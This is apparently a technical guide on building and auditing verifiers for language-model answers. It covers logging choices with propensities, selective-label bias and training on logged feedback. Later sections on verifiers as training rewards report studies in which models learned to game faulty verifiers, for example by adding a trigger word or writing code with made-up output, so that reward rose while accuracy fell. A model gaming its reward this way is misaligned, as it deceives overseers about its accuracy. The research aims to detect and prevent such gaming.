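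Stopping at the first accepted answer is a more dependable saving, because further candidates can't improve a pipeline that picks at random among accepted answers. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, this used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised success by only about half a point, but most of these problems were too hard for any of the generators.

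Bae shows that it is often wrong to give harder questions more attempts, as many published methods do. If each attempt at a question has probability $p$ of being right, then after $k$ attempts, one more raises the chance of at least one right answer by $p(1-p)^k$. A sixteenth attempt adds 2.4 percentage points if $p$ is 0.06, but only 0.1 if $p$ is 0.001 and almost nothing if $p$ is 0.5. The extra attempts should therefore go to questions of intermediate difficulty. The best rule that favoured hard questions captured half or more of the possible gain on test sets that the generator mostly solved, but at most 13% on those it mostly failed, even though Bae gave the rule the true value of $p$ for every question.

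The developer usually doesn't know $p$, but a related model's past results on the same questions can help estimate it. Bae used such results to decide which unsolved question to try next, and a perfect verifier confirmed each success. On MATH problems with Pythia-1.4B, a very weak model, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27% at an average of 16 attempts per problem. For new questions, estimates that take less compute, such as a language model's difficulty ratings, gave little or no benefit.

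False acceptances can remove most of that gain. In a separate run, using past results added 11.1 points with a perfect verifier, 6.7 with a false-accept rate of 2% and 0.6 with a rate of 5%. Rejecting 20% of right answers did no harm. False acceptances do more damage because the system stops working on a question once the verifier accepts an answer. At a false-accept rate of 5%, a question the model can't solve has a 56% chance of a false acceptance within 16 attempts. The system then stops with a wrong answer, so knowing better which questions are hopeless saves few attempts.

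*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that verification didn't help, and sometimes did significant harm, when a plain vote was already as accurate as any choice among the candidates could be. In other cases, the verifier was more accurate when it answered the question itself than when it chose among the generator's candidates. Answering directly also used less compute because the verifier didn't have to read the candidates. Developers whose verifier is a stronger model than the generator should first compare the verifier's accuracy at answering with its accuracy at selecting.

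## Building verifier training data from logged selections

A deployed system can collect training labels for a better verifier by recording which answer it chose and whether that answer later proved right. For example, a support system might send a customer's message to the billing team, whose staff either deal with it or pass it on. Nobody has to write an answer key first, whereas Cobbe and colleagues needed one for every problem their verifier trained on. The drawback is that the old verifier influences which answers get an outcome. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluation data often comes from the system people want to improve.

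### What each record must hold

| Field | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, exactly as the system saw it | Later edits would change what the verifier had to judge |
| All candidates or options, in order | Unchosen candidates can get labels too, and "option B" means nothing without the order |
| Each candidate's extracted answer and score | They show which answers the old verifier passed over |
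| The choice and its propensity | The propensity shows how often the system would have made this choice |
| The outcome, its source and its date | A user's complaint and an expert's check deserve different trust |
| Versions of the verifier, generator and extraction program | Error rates from one version may not hold for the next |

An option's propensity is the probability that the system chooses it. If a system returns the top-scoring of four options 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random, the top option has a propensity of 92.5% and each of the others has 2.5%. The program should log the chosen option's propensity at the moment of choice, because recomputing it later requires the same verifier, prompt and settings.

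*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes several less obvious logging errors from building a Microsoft service that learns from its own choices. On the MSN news site, editors sometimes locked an article in place, overriding the algorithm. Typical systems record only the editor's choice, so the log would pair that article with the propensity of the one the algorithm chose. The log therefore needs to include both the algorithm's choice and the override.

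Delayed feedback causes another error. Readers click quickly on clickbait, so a model that trains on feedback as it arrives will temporarily favour clickbait. The Microsoft service avoids this by waiting the same length of time for every record before using it. The same rule makes sense for a support system, where someone may notice a wrong routing within an hour but a right one produces no event. A choice then counts as right if nobody corrects it within, for example, a week.

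### From outcomes to labels

When a question has exactly one right answer and the selected answer is confirmed, you can label every candidate with that answer as right and all the others as wrong. If the selected answer is refuted, you can label only the candidates that share it, all as wrong.

In the three invented records below, the system returns the highest-scoring answer 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the distinct answers.

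| Record | Answers of the five candidates | Score of each answer | Choice | Propensity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 18, 18, 24, 12 | 18: 0.9; 24: 0.3; 12: 0.2 | 18 | 0.933 | Right |
| 2 | 40, 40, 45, 45, 50 | 40: 0.7; 45: 0.6; 50: 0.1 | 40 | 0.933 | Wrong |
| 3 | 7, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 7: 0.8; 9: 0.4 | 9 | 0.05 | Right |

Records 1 and 3 each give three examples labelled right and two labelled wrong. Record 2 gives two examples labelled wrong and leaves three candidates unlabelled, since the right answer could be 45, 50 or something no candidate contains. The developer now has 12 examples from 15 candidates. Each example consists of a question, one candidate and a label.

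Record 3 is the most valuable because the old verifier ranked the wrong answer first. Without the random pick, the system would have returned 7, the outcome would have shown that 7 was wrong, and the three correct candidates would have stayed unlabelled.

Developers can fill in missing labels by elimination for a yes-or-no question, because a refuted "yes" makes "no" right. With four options, a refutation still leaves three, and the developer shouldn't label the best-scoring one as right. In open questions, even the last remaining answer may be wrong, because the generator may never have produced the right one.

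Confirming one answer doesn't always mean the others are wrong. For example, two teams may both be able to handle a message. And if the equivalence test treats 3/8 and 0.375 as different answers, confirming 3/8 labels 0.375 as wrong, and the new verifier learns to reject it.

### What the log leaves out

A log contains many wrong answers that the old verifier scored highly, which are useful for training it to reject such answers. Right answers that the verifier ranked below a wrong one are mostly missing, because in those cases the system returns the wrong answer and the right candidate gets no label.

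In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 360 of the 400 right ones and 120 of the 600 wrong ones. If the system checks one answer per question and returns it only if the verifier accepts it, the log has outcomes for just those 480 accepted answers. The precision computed from them, 75%, is correct. But the log leaves out the 40 right answers the verifier rejected, so the true-accept rate computed from it is 100% instead of 90%.

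Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors rarely take a biopsy from a patient whose scan looks normal, so studies seldom discover the cancers that scans miss. When only patients with a positive test get the definitive one, a study overestimates sensitivity (the medical name for the true-accept rate) and underestimates specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the test clears), according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* says that precision is unbiased, but only if the test result alone determined who got the definitive test. Precision measured from a log is therefore also suspect if users report errors more readily on some questions than on others.

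Begg and Greenes developed an early correction. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among each group's biopsies to the whole group. This gives an estimated 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones, so the scan caught 67 of 117, or 57%.

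The same arithmetic works for a verifier if someone checks a random sample of the rejected answers. The earlier example has 520 rejected answers, and checking 52 of them should turn up about four right ones. Multiplying by ten gives 40 false rejections and a true-accept rate of 360 out of 400, or 90%. Adding the 52 checks to the log without this scaling would give 360 out of 364, or 99%.

However, the corrected result depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of cervical cancer screening that reported 100% after correction, where a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. Four right answers among 52 checks are consistent with a true-accept rate from about 79% to 97%. With 400 checks and the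 same proportions, the range would narrow to about 87% to 93%.

In research on algorithmic decisions, the same difficulty is called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. Program logs have one advantage over court records, because a program's choice depends only on data it can record, while a judge may act on something the file omits, but this advantage is lost when people override the program's choices.

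De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments for a biased sample often fail, even with everything on record. One obvious reason is that weighting can make a rare case count for more but can't supply a case missing from the log. A bigger log of the same kind may not help either, because training only on accepted cases can mean minimising the wrong quantity, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows.

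The remedy is to add some randomness to the system's selections. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates claims and updates its fraud model from the results. When the insurer always investigated the claims with the highest predicted fraud probability, the model could fail to learn the true pattern however many claims it saw. The model appeared to learn the pattern correctly when the insurer instead drew claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability.

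Random sampling has to include the rejected candidates. Sampling only among the answers that passed a threshold adds variety to the log but still gives every answer below the threshold a propensity of zero. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes this point about systems that decide which of their own proposals to carry out. It suggests either having the system occasionally choose at random from the whole set or having people check a sample of the rejected candidates at a known rate.

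Random choices reduce accuracy. If the top choice on four-option questions is right 80% of the time, replacing 10% of choices with random ones lowers accuracy by 5.5 points, and replacing 1% lowers it by about half a point. This loss may be acceptable for sorting messages but not for medical advice, where it is better to run checks that users don't see.

### Training on the chosen option's probability

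Many developers fine-tune only on confirmed choices and discard the rest. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, compared this with a method that also learns from refuted choices. The study used a small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, which takes a question and its options and assigns a probability to each option letter. The model verifies the whole list in a single pass without generating text.

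Yuan first trained the model on other classification tasks and then let it choose answers on Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank sorted by what the customer wants. Each message became a question with ten options: the right intent, eight wrong ones and "other", which was never right. The model sampled an option from its own probabilities 90% of the time and picked one uniformly at random the other 10%. Its top choice was right 83.6% of the time, but the logged choices were right only 73.9% of the time, so exploring this way lowered accuracy by 9.7 percentage points. The log recorded each choice, its propensity and whether it was right.

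Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the logged choice, and let $r$ be 1 if that choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training loss for the record is the Brier score

$$L = (r - p)^2,$$

and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

$$\nabla L = -2\,(r - p)\,\nabla p.$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so a confirmed choice becomes more probable and a refuted one less. The push grows with the gap between prediction and outcome. If $p$ is 0.7, a confirmation pushes the probability up with strength $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and a refutation pushes it down with strength $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$. If such choices are right exactly 70% of the time, the pushes cancel, because $0.7 \times 0.6$ equals $0.3 \times 1.4$. The probability therefore settles at the true frequency, which makes the score "proper".

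The probabilities of all options add up to one, so lowering the probability of a refuted option raises the others without assuming which of them is right. Yuan also tried the log score, which uses $-\log p$ for a confirmed choice and $-\log(1-p)$ for a refuted one. The two scores gave about the same accuracy, with three training runs of each.

The table shows results after training on 5,000 logged choices. "Full labels" means the training data included the right option for every question. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. All figures are percentages.

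| Training data | Banking77 accuracy, 0.6B | Calibration error, 0.6B | Banking77 accuracy, 1.7B | Emotion accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from the log | 85.1 | 6.3 | 84.8 | 54.0 |
| Confirmed choices only | 90.5 | 7.8 | 91.3 | 61.5 |
| All logged outcomes | 93.1 | 2.5 | 94.7 | 82.7 |
| Full labels | 94.6 | 2.2 | 95.3 | 87.1 |

On Banking77, learning from refuted choices as well as confirmed ones closed more than half of the gap between learning from confirmed choices alone and learning from full labels. The benefit was far larger on the emotion task, which is to identify which of six emotions a message expresses. Fewer than half of the logged choices in that task were right, so discarding the refuted ones removed most of the log.

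Training on 3,342 confirmed choices gave 90.5% on Banking77, while training on full labels for only 1,800 questions gave 92.4%, so the number of labels doesn't explain why confirmed choices are weaker. They come mostly from questions that the starting model could already answer, so training on them adds less.

With only 500 logged choices, the two methods tied on Banking77. A developer who needs only better calibration can simply fit a single number, called a temperature, that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. This reduced the calibration error to 2.0% but left accuracy at 85.1%.

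### Errors above a confidence threshold

Many systems act on an answer only if its probability is above some threshold and send the rest to a person. At a threshold of 0.95, the model trained on confirmed choices kept 91.6% of the 3,080 test questions and was right on 94.2% of those, with about 164 confident errors. The model trained on all outcomes kept 74.3% and was right on 98.6% of those, with about 32 confident errors.

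This difference is partly because the second model answered fewer questions. A fairer comparison is how many questions each model can answer with an error rate of at most 5%. By that measure, the model trained on all outcomes could answer 95.7% of questions, and the model trained on confirmed choices could answer 88.8%. On the emotion task, the figures were 59.5% and 3.2%.

### Why propensity weights made no difference

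A common way to correct a biased log is to weight each record by $1/q$, where $q$ is the propensity, so a choice the system makes one time in 40 counts 40 times. Yuan tested weighted versions of the training methods, and none was clearly more accurate than the unweighted Brier loss. A weighted Brier loss came within 0.1 points of the unweighted version.

The loss scores each option separately. If an option is right 30% of the time on questions of some kind, the best probability for it is 30%, whether the log contains ten such choices or a thousand. A weight multiplies that option's confirmed and refuted cases equally, so the best probability stays at 30%. Weights matter only when the model can't fit all options at once and must trade errors on some for errors on others.

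In a related result, Revelas and colleagues prove that an insurer can update its model with the same formula as if it had picked claims at random, as long as the selection depends only on past observations. But their simulated insurer could still fail to learn when it always picked the top claims. Logged selections therefore need to include random choices, even though they may not need to be weighted. In Yuan's Banking77 log, 58% of the refuted choices were options other than the model's top one, and the log would have contained none of these without random sampling.

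The finding comes from one log, in which every option had a real chance of selection. Yuan didn't test more elaborate propensity-based methods, such as doubly robust estimation, which combines a prediction of each outcome with a weighted correction.

### When some outcomes are wrong

Real outcomes contain mistakes. A customer may give up after a wrong routing, or staff may reopen a case that was handled correctly. Yuan simulated this by flipping a known share $f$ of the outcomes. If a choice is right with probability $P$, the log then shows it as right with probability

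$$f + (1 - 2f)\,P.$$

A model trained on this log learns the distorted figure. With 20% of outcomes flipped, a choice that is right 90% of the time appears right 74% of the time. The correction inverts the formula:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f}.$$

This turns 0.74 back into 0.9. It is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with a true-accept rate of $1-f$ and a false-accept rate of $f$. It has the same weakness of amplifying any error in $p$, by a factor of 2.5 when $f = 0.3$.

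| Outcomes flipped | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error after correction | Accuracy without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 2.6% | – | 93.3% |
| 10% | 92.3% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 16.4% | 5.1% | 81.3% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 21.4% | 6.8% | 73.4% |

The last column shows that overfitting is a greater danger than poor calibration. After enough passes over the log, the model memorised the flipped outcomes, and with 30% of outcomes flipped it ended up worse than before training. Yuan avoided this by holding out the last tenth of the log and keeping the version of the model that best predicted the outcomes there. The held-out outcomes can be as noisy as the rest, so this method doesn't need a set of correct labels.

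In practice, logged outcomes are unlikely to have the same error rate for right and wrong choices. If users often ignore wrong answers but seldom complain about right ones, many wrong choices will appear confirmed and few right ones will appear refuted. The developer can measure the two error rates by having experts check some logged outcomes, then use those rates in the general form of the Rogan–Gladen formula.

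### A reward that favoured wrong options

The Brier score works as a loss but failed badly when Yuan used it as a reward in reinforcement learning. The run sampled four options per question, gave each a reward of $1 - (r-p)^2$, and made options with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.6 and two wrong options have 0.3 and 0.1. The right option gets a reward of $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$, while the wrong options get $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$ and $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$. The least likely wrong option gets the highest reward because assigning a low probability to a wrong option is a good forecast. The procedure then raises that probability. With only two options, both always get the same reward, so the model learns nothing.

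Yuan proves that, on average, this reward never makes the right option more likely. Accuracy fell from 63.6% to 11.1% on one set of sentiment ratings and from 50.5% to 4.4% on Yelp star ratings. It fell by less than one percentage point on questions the model already answered confidently, because the four samples were usually identical and so produced no change. A developer who tested only on those questions could easily have missed the larger drops.

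The loss avoids the problem because its gradient accounts for how the score changes with $p$, while the reward treats the score as fixed. Rewards of $r$ and $r - p$ also worked and restored accuracy on the first set to about 62%. The collapse occurred in a single run, but the algebra makes it unsurprising.

Yuan's positive results deserve more caution. The feedback was simulated from known labels, the model that produced the log was also the starting point for training, and training on confirmed choices had only one run per setting. On Banking77, 27% of the refuted choices were "other", so the model could improve just by learning never to choose it. The emotion task has no such option and showed a larger gain, which suggests that this shortcut doesn't fully explain the results. Training on the log also lowered accuracy on the original task by 2.7 to 4.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for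 training on confirmed choices only.

### Copying, clicks and silence

Users rarely report whether an answer was right, but they leave indirect signs, such as copying it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain that users copy an answer only if they both like it and are inclined to copy it, so an uncopied answer can't be treated as a negative example. Someone who looks up a fact may copy it into a document, but people seldom copy a line from a casual conversation, even a good one.

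Let $y$ be the chance that an answer is good and $c$ the chance that a user copies a good one. If nobody copies bad answers, the chance that an uncopied answer is good is

$$\frac{y\,(1-c)}{1 - y\,c}.$$

With $y = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, 54% of uncopied answers are good. If users copy only 5% of good answers, the share rises to 69%. In both cases, labelling uncopied answers as wrong would mislabel most of them.

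The paper's method trains two predictors together, one for whether the user likes the answer and one for whether the user gives feedback. It then treats each uncopied answer as partly good and partly bad, according to their estimates. This provably removes the bias if the estimates are correct, but the log alone can't confirm that they are. For example, a copy rate of 35% fits equally well if 70% of answers are good and users copy half of those, or if half are good and users copy 70% of those. The experiments also used simulated copying, generated from datasets with explicit ratings.

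People copy answers that look right, so a verifier trained on copied answers could learn to prefer the confident style that misled users. For discrete answers, an event that depends on correctness, such as another team taking over a misrouted message, is a better signal.

### Labels from another model

Developers can also have a model assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to candidates that outcomes don't label. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, trained a verifier on a small model's answers to 200 mathematics questions with known answers. They used it to judge the model's answers to 100,000 questions without known answers and kept only the 2,911 that it accepted with the most confidence.

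| Data used to fine-tune the generator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled questions | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled questions and 2,911 pseudo-labelled ones | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled questions | 30.6% |

The pseudo-labels were nearly as useful as real ones. However, the experiment used another 500 labelled questions to decide when to stop training, so it required 700 labels rather than 200. The model had only half a billion parameters.

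Kato and colleagues used the labels to train the generator. Training the next verifier on the old one's judgments is riskier, because each of the old verifier's mistakes becomes a wrong label. Keeping only its confident judgments still leaves in the mistakes it made confidently. The labels should come from a source that makes different errors, such as a stronger model or a program that checks answers. The developer should also mark the labeled examples so that they never enter a test set.

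### Balancing right and wrong examples

If 90% of logged choices are right, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, and training may make little progress beyond that. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge their own mathematics answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers in every batch. They also drew the answers from many questions so that a few couldn't dominate the training.

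After training with this recipe, a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged 62% of another model's solutions correctly, up from 46%. The same training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging solutions from 64% to 70%, but training it only to solve problems raised that accuracy to 69%, so learning to verify added little for the larger model.

A verifier trained on a balanced set, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, gives probabilities for that mixture. If only 20% of answers are right in use, the developer should multiply the odds by 0.2/0.8. For example, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in the balanced data, which become 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. This correction doesn't change the order of the candidates, so best-of-N doesn't need it, but a threshold for abstaining does.

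Chen and colleagues dropped questions for which every sampled answer was wrong, because such questions usually exceed the model's ability. That makes sense for a verifier that only chooses among candidates, but one that must also decide when to return no answer needs examples from those questions, since abstaining is the only good response to them.

Balancing the number of right and wrong examples doesn't balance their style. If the old verifier scored long answers higher, the wrong answers it selected will tend to be long, so the developer may also need to match right and wrong examples in length.

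### Splitting by question

All candidates for a question should go into the same split, whether training, tuning or test. If each question has six candidates and the developer assigns 20% of candidates to the test set at random, almost every test candidate will have at least one other candidate for the same question in the training set. A verifier that memorises that the answer to a particular question is 18 will then score well on the test set but fail on new questions.

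Repeated questions can cause the same leak between training and test data, even when their record numbers differ. Yuan removed 30 Banking77 messages that matched the test set and 31 that repeated other messages. The share of repeats could be much higher in a support log, because many customers ask the same thing in nearly the same words. Taking the test questions from a later period than the training questions is also sensible, since the verifier will have to judge future questions.

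In *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) trained a verifier for camera details that language models extract from text, using separate sets for training, choosing thresholds and final testing. The verifier is a small classifier that learns from triples of query, output and label. The system scored 0.890 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The score dropped to 0.695 with a verifier that wasn't given the query, so the original verifier didn't rely on the output's style alone.

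Kotte also left two of the six generators out of training, and the system still scored 0.874 or 0.884, depending on which two. But the system combines all six generators' outputs into a single answer, so it could have relied mainly on the four familiar ones. These scores don't show how well the verifier judged the other two. To learn how a verifier handles a new generator, the developer should test it on that generator's answers alone.

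### Audits that keep the next log usable

Propensities are useful even if they don't improve training, because they let a developer estimate how well a new verifier would have chosen without deploying it. Agarwal and colleagues describe the simplest method, inverse propensity scoring. It counts only the records in which the new verifier would have made the logged choice, and divides each outcome by the propensity:

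$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{new choice}_i = \text{logged choice}_i]\;\frac{r_i}{q_i}.$$

Take 10,000 logged four-option questions, with propensities of 0.925 for the old verifier's favourite and 0.025 for each other option. The new verifier has the same favourite on 8,000 questions. The log contains this choice about 7,400 times, and 6,660 of those choices were right. On the other 2,000 questions, the log contains the new verifier's favourite only about 50 times, and 30 of those were right. The estimate is

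$$\frac{6{,}660/0.925 + 30/0.025}{10{,}000} = 84\%.$$

The second term is based on only 30 right choices, each counted 40 times, so the estimate could easily be off by four points in either direction. Making more choices at random would narrow this range but would also give users more wrong answers.

An audit gives the same information without changing what users receive. An expert answers a random sample of logged questions without seeing the system's choice, and the expert's answer is used to label every candidate. The sampling rate should be fixed in advance and shouldn't depend on the verifier's scores. Otherwise the audit may never include the questions on which the verifier is most confidently wrong.

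Most audits will confirm that the system was right. With 50,000 questions a month and an audit rate of 1%, an expert would answer 500. If the system is wrong on 20% of questions and a right candidate exists in half of those cases, the expert would find only about 50 questions on which the verifier chose a wrong answer over a right one. The developer can find more by also auditing, for example, a tenth of all refuted choices. The developer can train on these extra records, but when estimating error rates has to weight each audited question by the inverse of its probability of being audited.

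A new verifier will make different mistakes, so its log will miss different right answers. The developer therefore has to continue the random audits after each update and record the verifier's version in every entry. The developer should also set aside some of the audited questions for testing only, because the audited questions are the only part of the log that the verifier's choices haven't affected.

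## Using the verifier as a training reward

Training a generator on a verifier's verdicts shifts its answers towards whatever the verifier accepts, so error rates measured before training no longer apply. Using the verifier only to select answers avoids this problem because the generator stays the same.

The usual training procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model in training writes a group of answers to each question, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

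*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, for an idealised version of GRPO, that training raises the model's probability of success. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof works for any reward that is either 0 or 1, so "success" means only that the verifier accepts the answer.

A verifier that accepts fewer than 2% of a model's wrong answers before training can still train the model to give mostly wrong answers to a hard question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 40% of the time, and another 1% of its answers are wrong but have a feature that makes the verifier accept them. The verifier rejects the other 59%, so its false-accept rate is 1.7%. If training multiplies both kinds of accepted answer by the same factor until no rejected ones remain, the model ends up right 98% of the time. The false-accept rate is then 100%, because the verifier accepts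 all the wrong answers that are left. On a hard question that the model first answers correctly only 0.1% of the time, the false-accept rate starts at 1.0%, but the same wrong answers would grow from 1% to 91% of all answers.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the verifier accepts a right answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, whatever else is true of the answer. If a share $p$ of the answers to a question is right, the average reward is $tp + f(1-p)$. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

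$$\text{right: } (t-f)(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } -(t-f)\,p.$$

Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects, and a fraction $p$ of the sampled answers are correct. With a perfect verifier, the advantage (reward minus mean reward) is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for an incorrect one. Random errors multiply both expected advantages by $t-f$, the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate.

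For example, with $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the average reward is 0.41. A right answer has an average advantage of 0.49, compared with 0.7 with a perfect verifier, and a wrong one has −0.21, compared with −0.3. The signal is 70% as strong, so in the simplest model, training takes about 1.4 times as many steps. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards lowers the 70% to about 65%.

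If $t$ equals $f$, the verdicts carry no information about correctness and the updates are noise. If $t$ is below $f$, training makes right answers less likely. With $t = 0.3$ and $f = 0.5$, right answers in the example have an average advantage of −0.14 and wrong ones have +0.06. *Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves for a simplified model of GRPO that wrong answers disappear when $t-f$ is positive and come to dominate when it is negative.

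Selection among many candidates depends on the ratio $t/f$ instead, so the best verifier for selection may not be the best for training. In the earlier example, the strict threshold ($t = 0.5$, $f = 0.01$) has a ratio of 50, and the lenient one ($t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$) has a ratio of 9, so the strict threshold is better for selection. The lenient threshold gives the stronger training signal, with $t - f$ equal to 0.8 rather than 0.49, provided that the errors stay random.

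### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to cause a verifier's random errors, because nothing in its answer affects how likely they are. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, which the model can learn to produce or avoid. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained models for 500 steps with deliberately faulty verifiers and measured true accuracy with a program that had the exact answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 new sums.

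| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
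| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random verifier errors lowered performance by 1.5 to 13.5 points. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format barely lowered it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese, though that may not suit the user.

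The systematic false acceptances were much more harmful. When the verifier accepted any response containing the opening word, the models still worked through the sum but began with that word. Once almost every response contained it, the verifier accepted everything and learning stopped. When the verifier accepted any response containing the programming word, the models wrote code and made up its output, so training rewarded a method that was usually wrong.

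Egashira and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to how often the trigger appears before training and whether responses that contain it are right more or less often than others. They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run each. Responses containing either of two phrases were slightly less accurate than others, by nearly the same amount. One phrase appeared in 5.9% of responses at the start, and the model dropped it and reached 89% accuracy. The other appeared in 12.8%, and the model ended at 2% accuracy. The model also learned to repeat the prompt, which contained the second phrase, so frequency may not fully explain the difference.

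A verifier with fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that passed by accepting near misses only above the right value, or only below it. Models trained this way did worse than those trained with the full range, perhaps because the reward pushed their estimates in one direction.

The outcome also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote the programming word, so that error did no harm. But accepting near misses made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance tried except 0.0001, where accuracy levelled off. The three-stage program Xin audited uses that same tolerance, so a bug that is negligible in grading could matter in training.

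The main pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the experiment used only one arithmetic task with planted errors, so it shows what such errors can do but not how often real verifiers have them.

### When reward and accuracy part

In one training run by Huang and colleagues, the rewards from a fine-tuned verifier rose sharply after about 450 iterations while true accuracy fell. They detected this by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o judge the model's answers. GPT-4o's judgments and the training reward stayed close until iteration 450, so a developer who stopped checking at iteration 400 would have concluded that the verifier was sound.

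Testing the verifiers on empty answers would not have shown which one would fail in training. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of answers made of empty symbols and the original accepted 23.6%, but training collapsed only with the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was not capable enough to find the original verifier's weaknesses. If so, the original could also fail with a stronger model.

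A later run used the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which had rejected almost all the patterned answers. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. The trained model reached 21.7% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for the model trained with the rule-based checker alone, a difference of about two questions out of 30.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when a rising reward hides falling accuracy. Let $A$ be the share of answers the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, accuracy is $A(1-q)$. It falls while the reward rises if

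$$A\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dA}{dt} > 0,$$

where $t$ now stands for training time. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% and the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%, accuracy falls from 45% to 42%.

Training can change the wrong share in two ways. First, accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so they tend to become more common. Second, learning from right answers can also favour wrong ones. If right answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted wrong answers sound more confident still, then training towards confidence favours the accepted wrong answers most. This second effect can also reduce the wrong share.

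Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. They compare possible worlds that share the same verifier but differ in whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. The verdicts are identical, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. For any accepted answer, a program that uses this record to label it right or wrong must be wrong at least half the time in one of the possible worlds. The proof assumes that nobody has other information about correctness, but a developer who opens the record and sees gibberish does have some.

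### Verifiers that are too lenient

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the true reward for every response can be computed. A 4-billion-parameter model had to say which features of a request made an access-control program allow or block it. Each request has ten features, and a computer can find the features that mattered by checking all 124,416 combinations. The answer is a set of features, like the answer to a question with several right options. The true reward is higher when the model cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

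They trained the model for 150 steps with the exact score and with several degraded versions of it. The table shows the true score after training, compared with 0.73 before. Where an entry has two figures, they come from two separate runs. The middle column gives the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half, measured on test explanations before training.

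| Verifier | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
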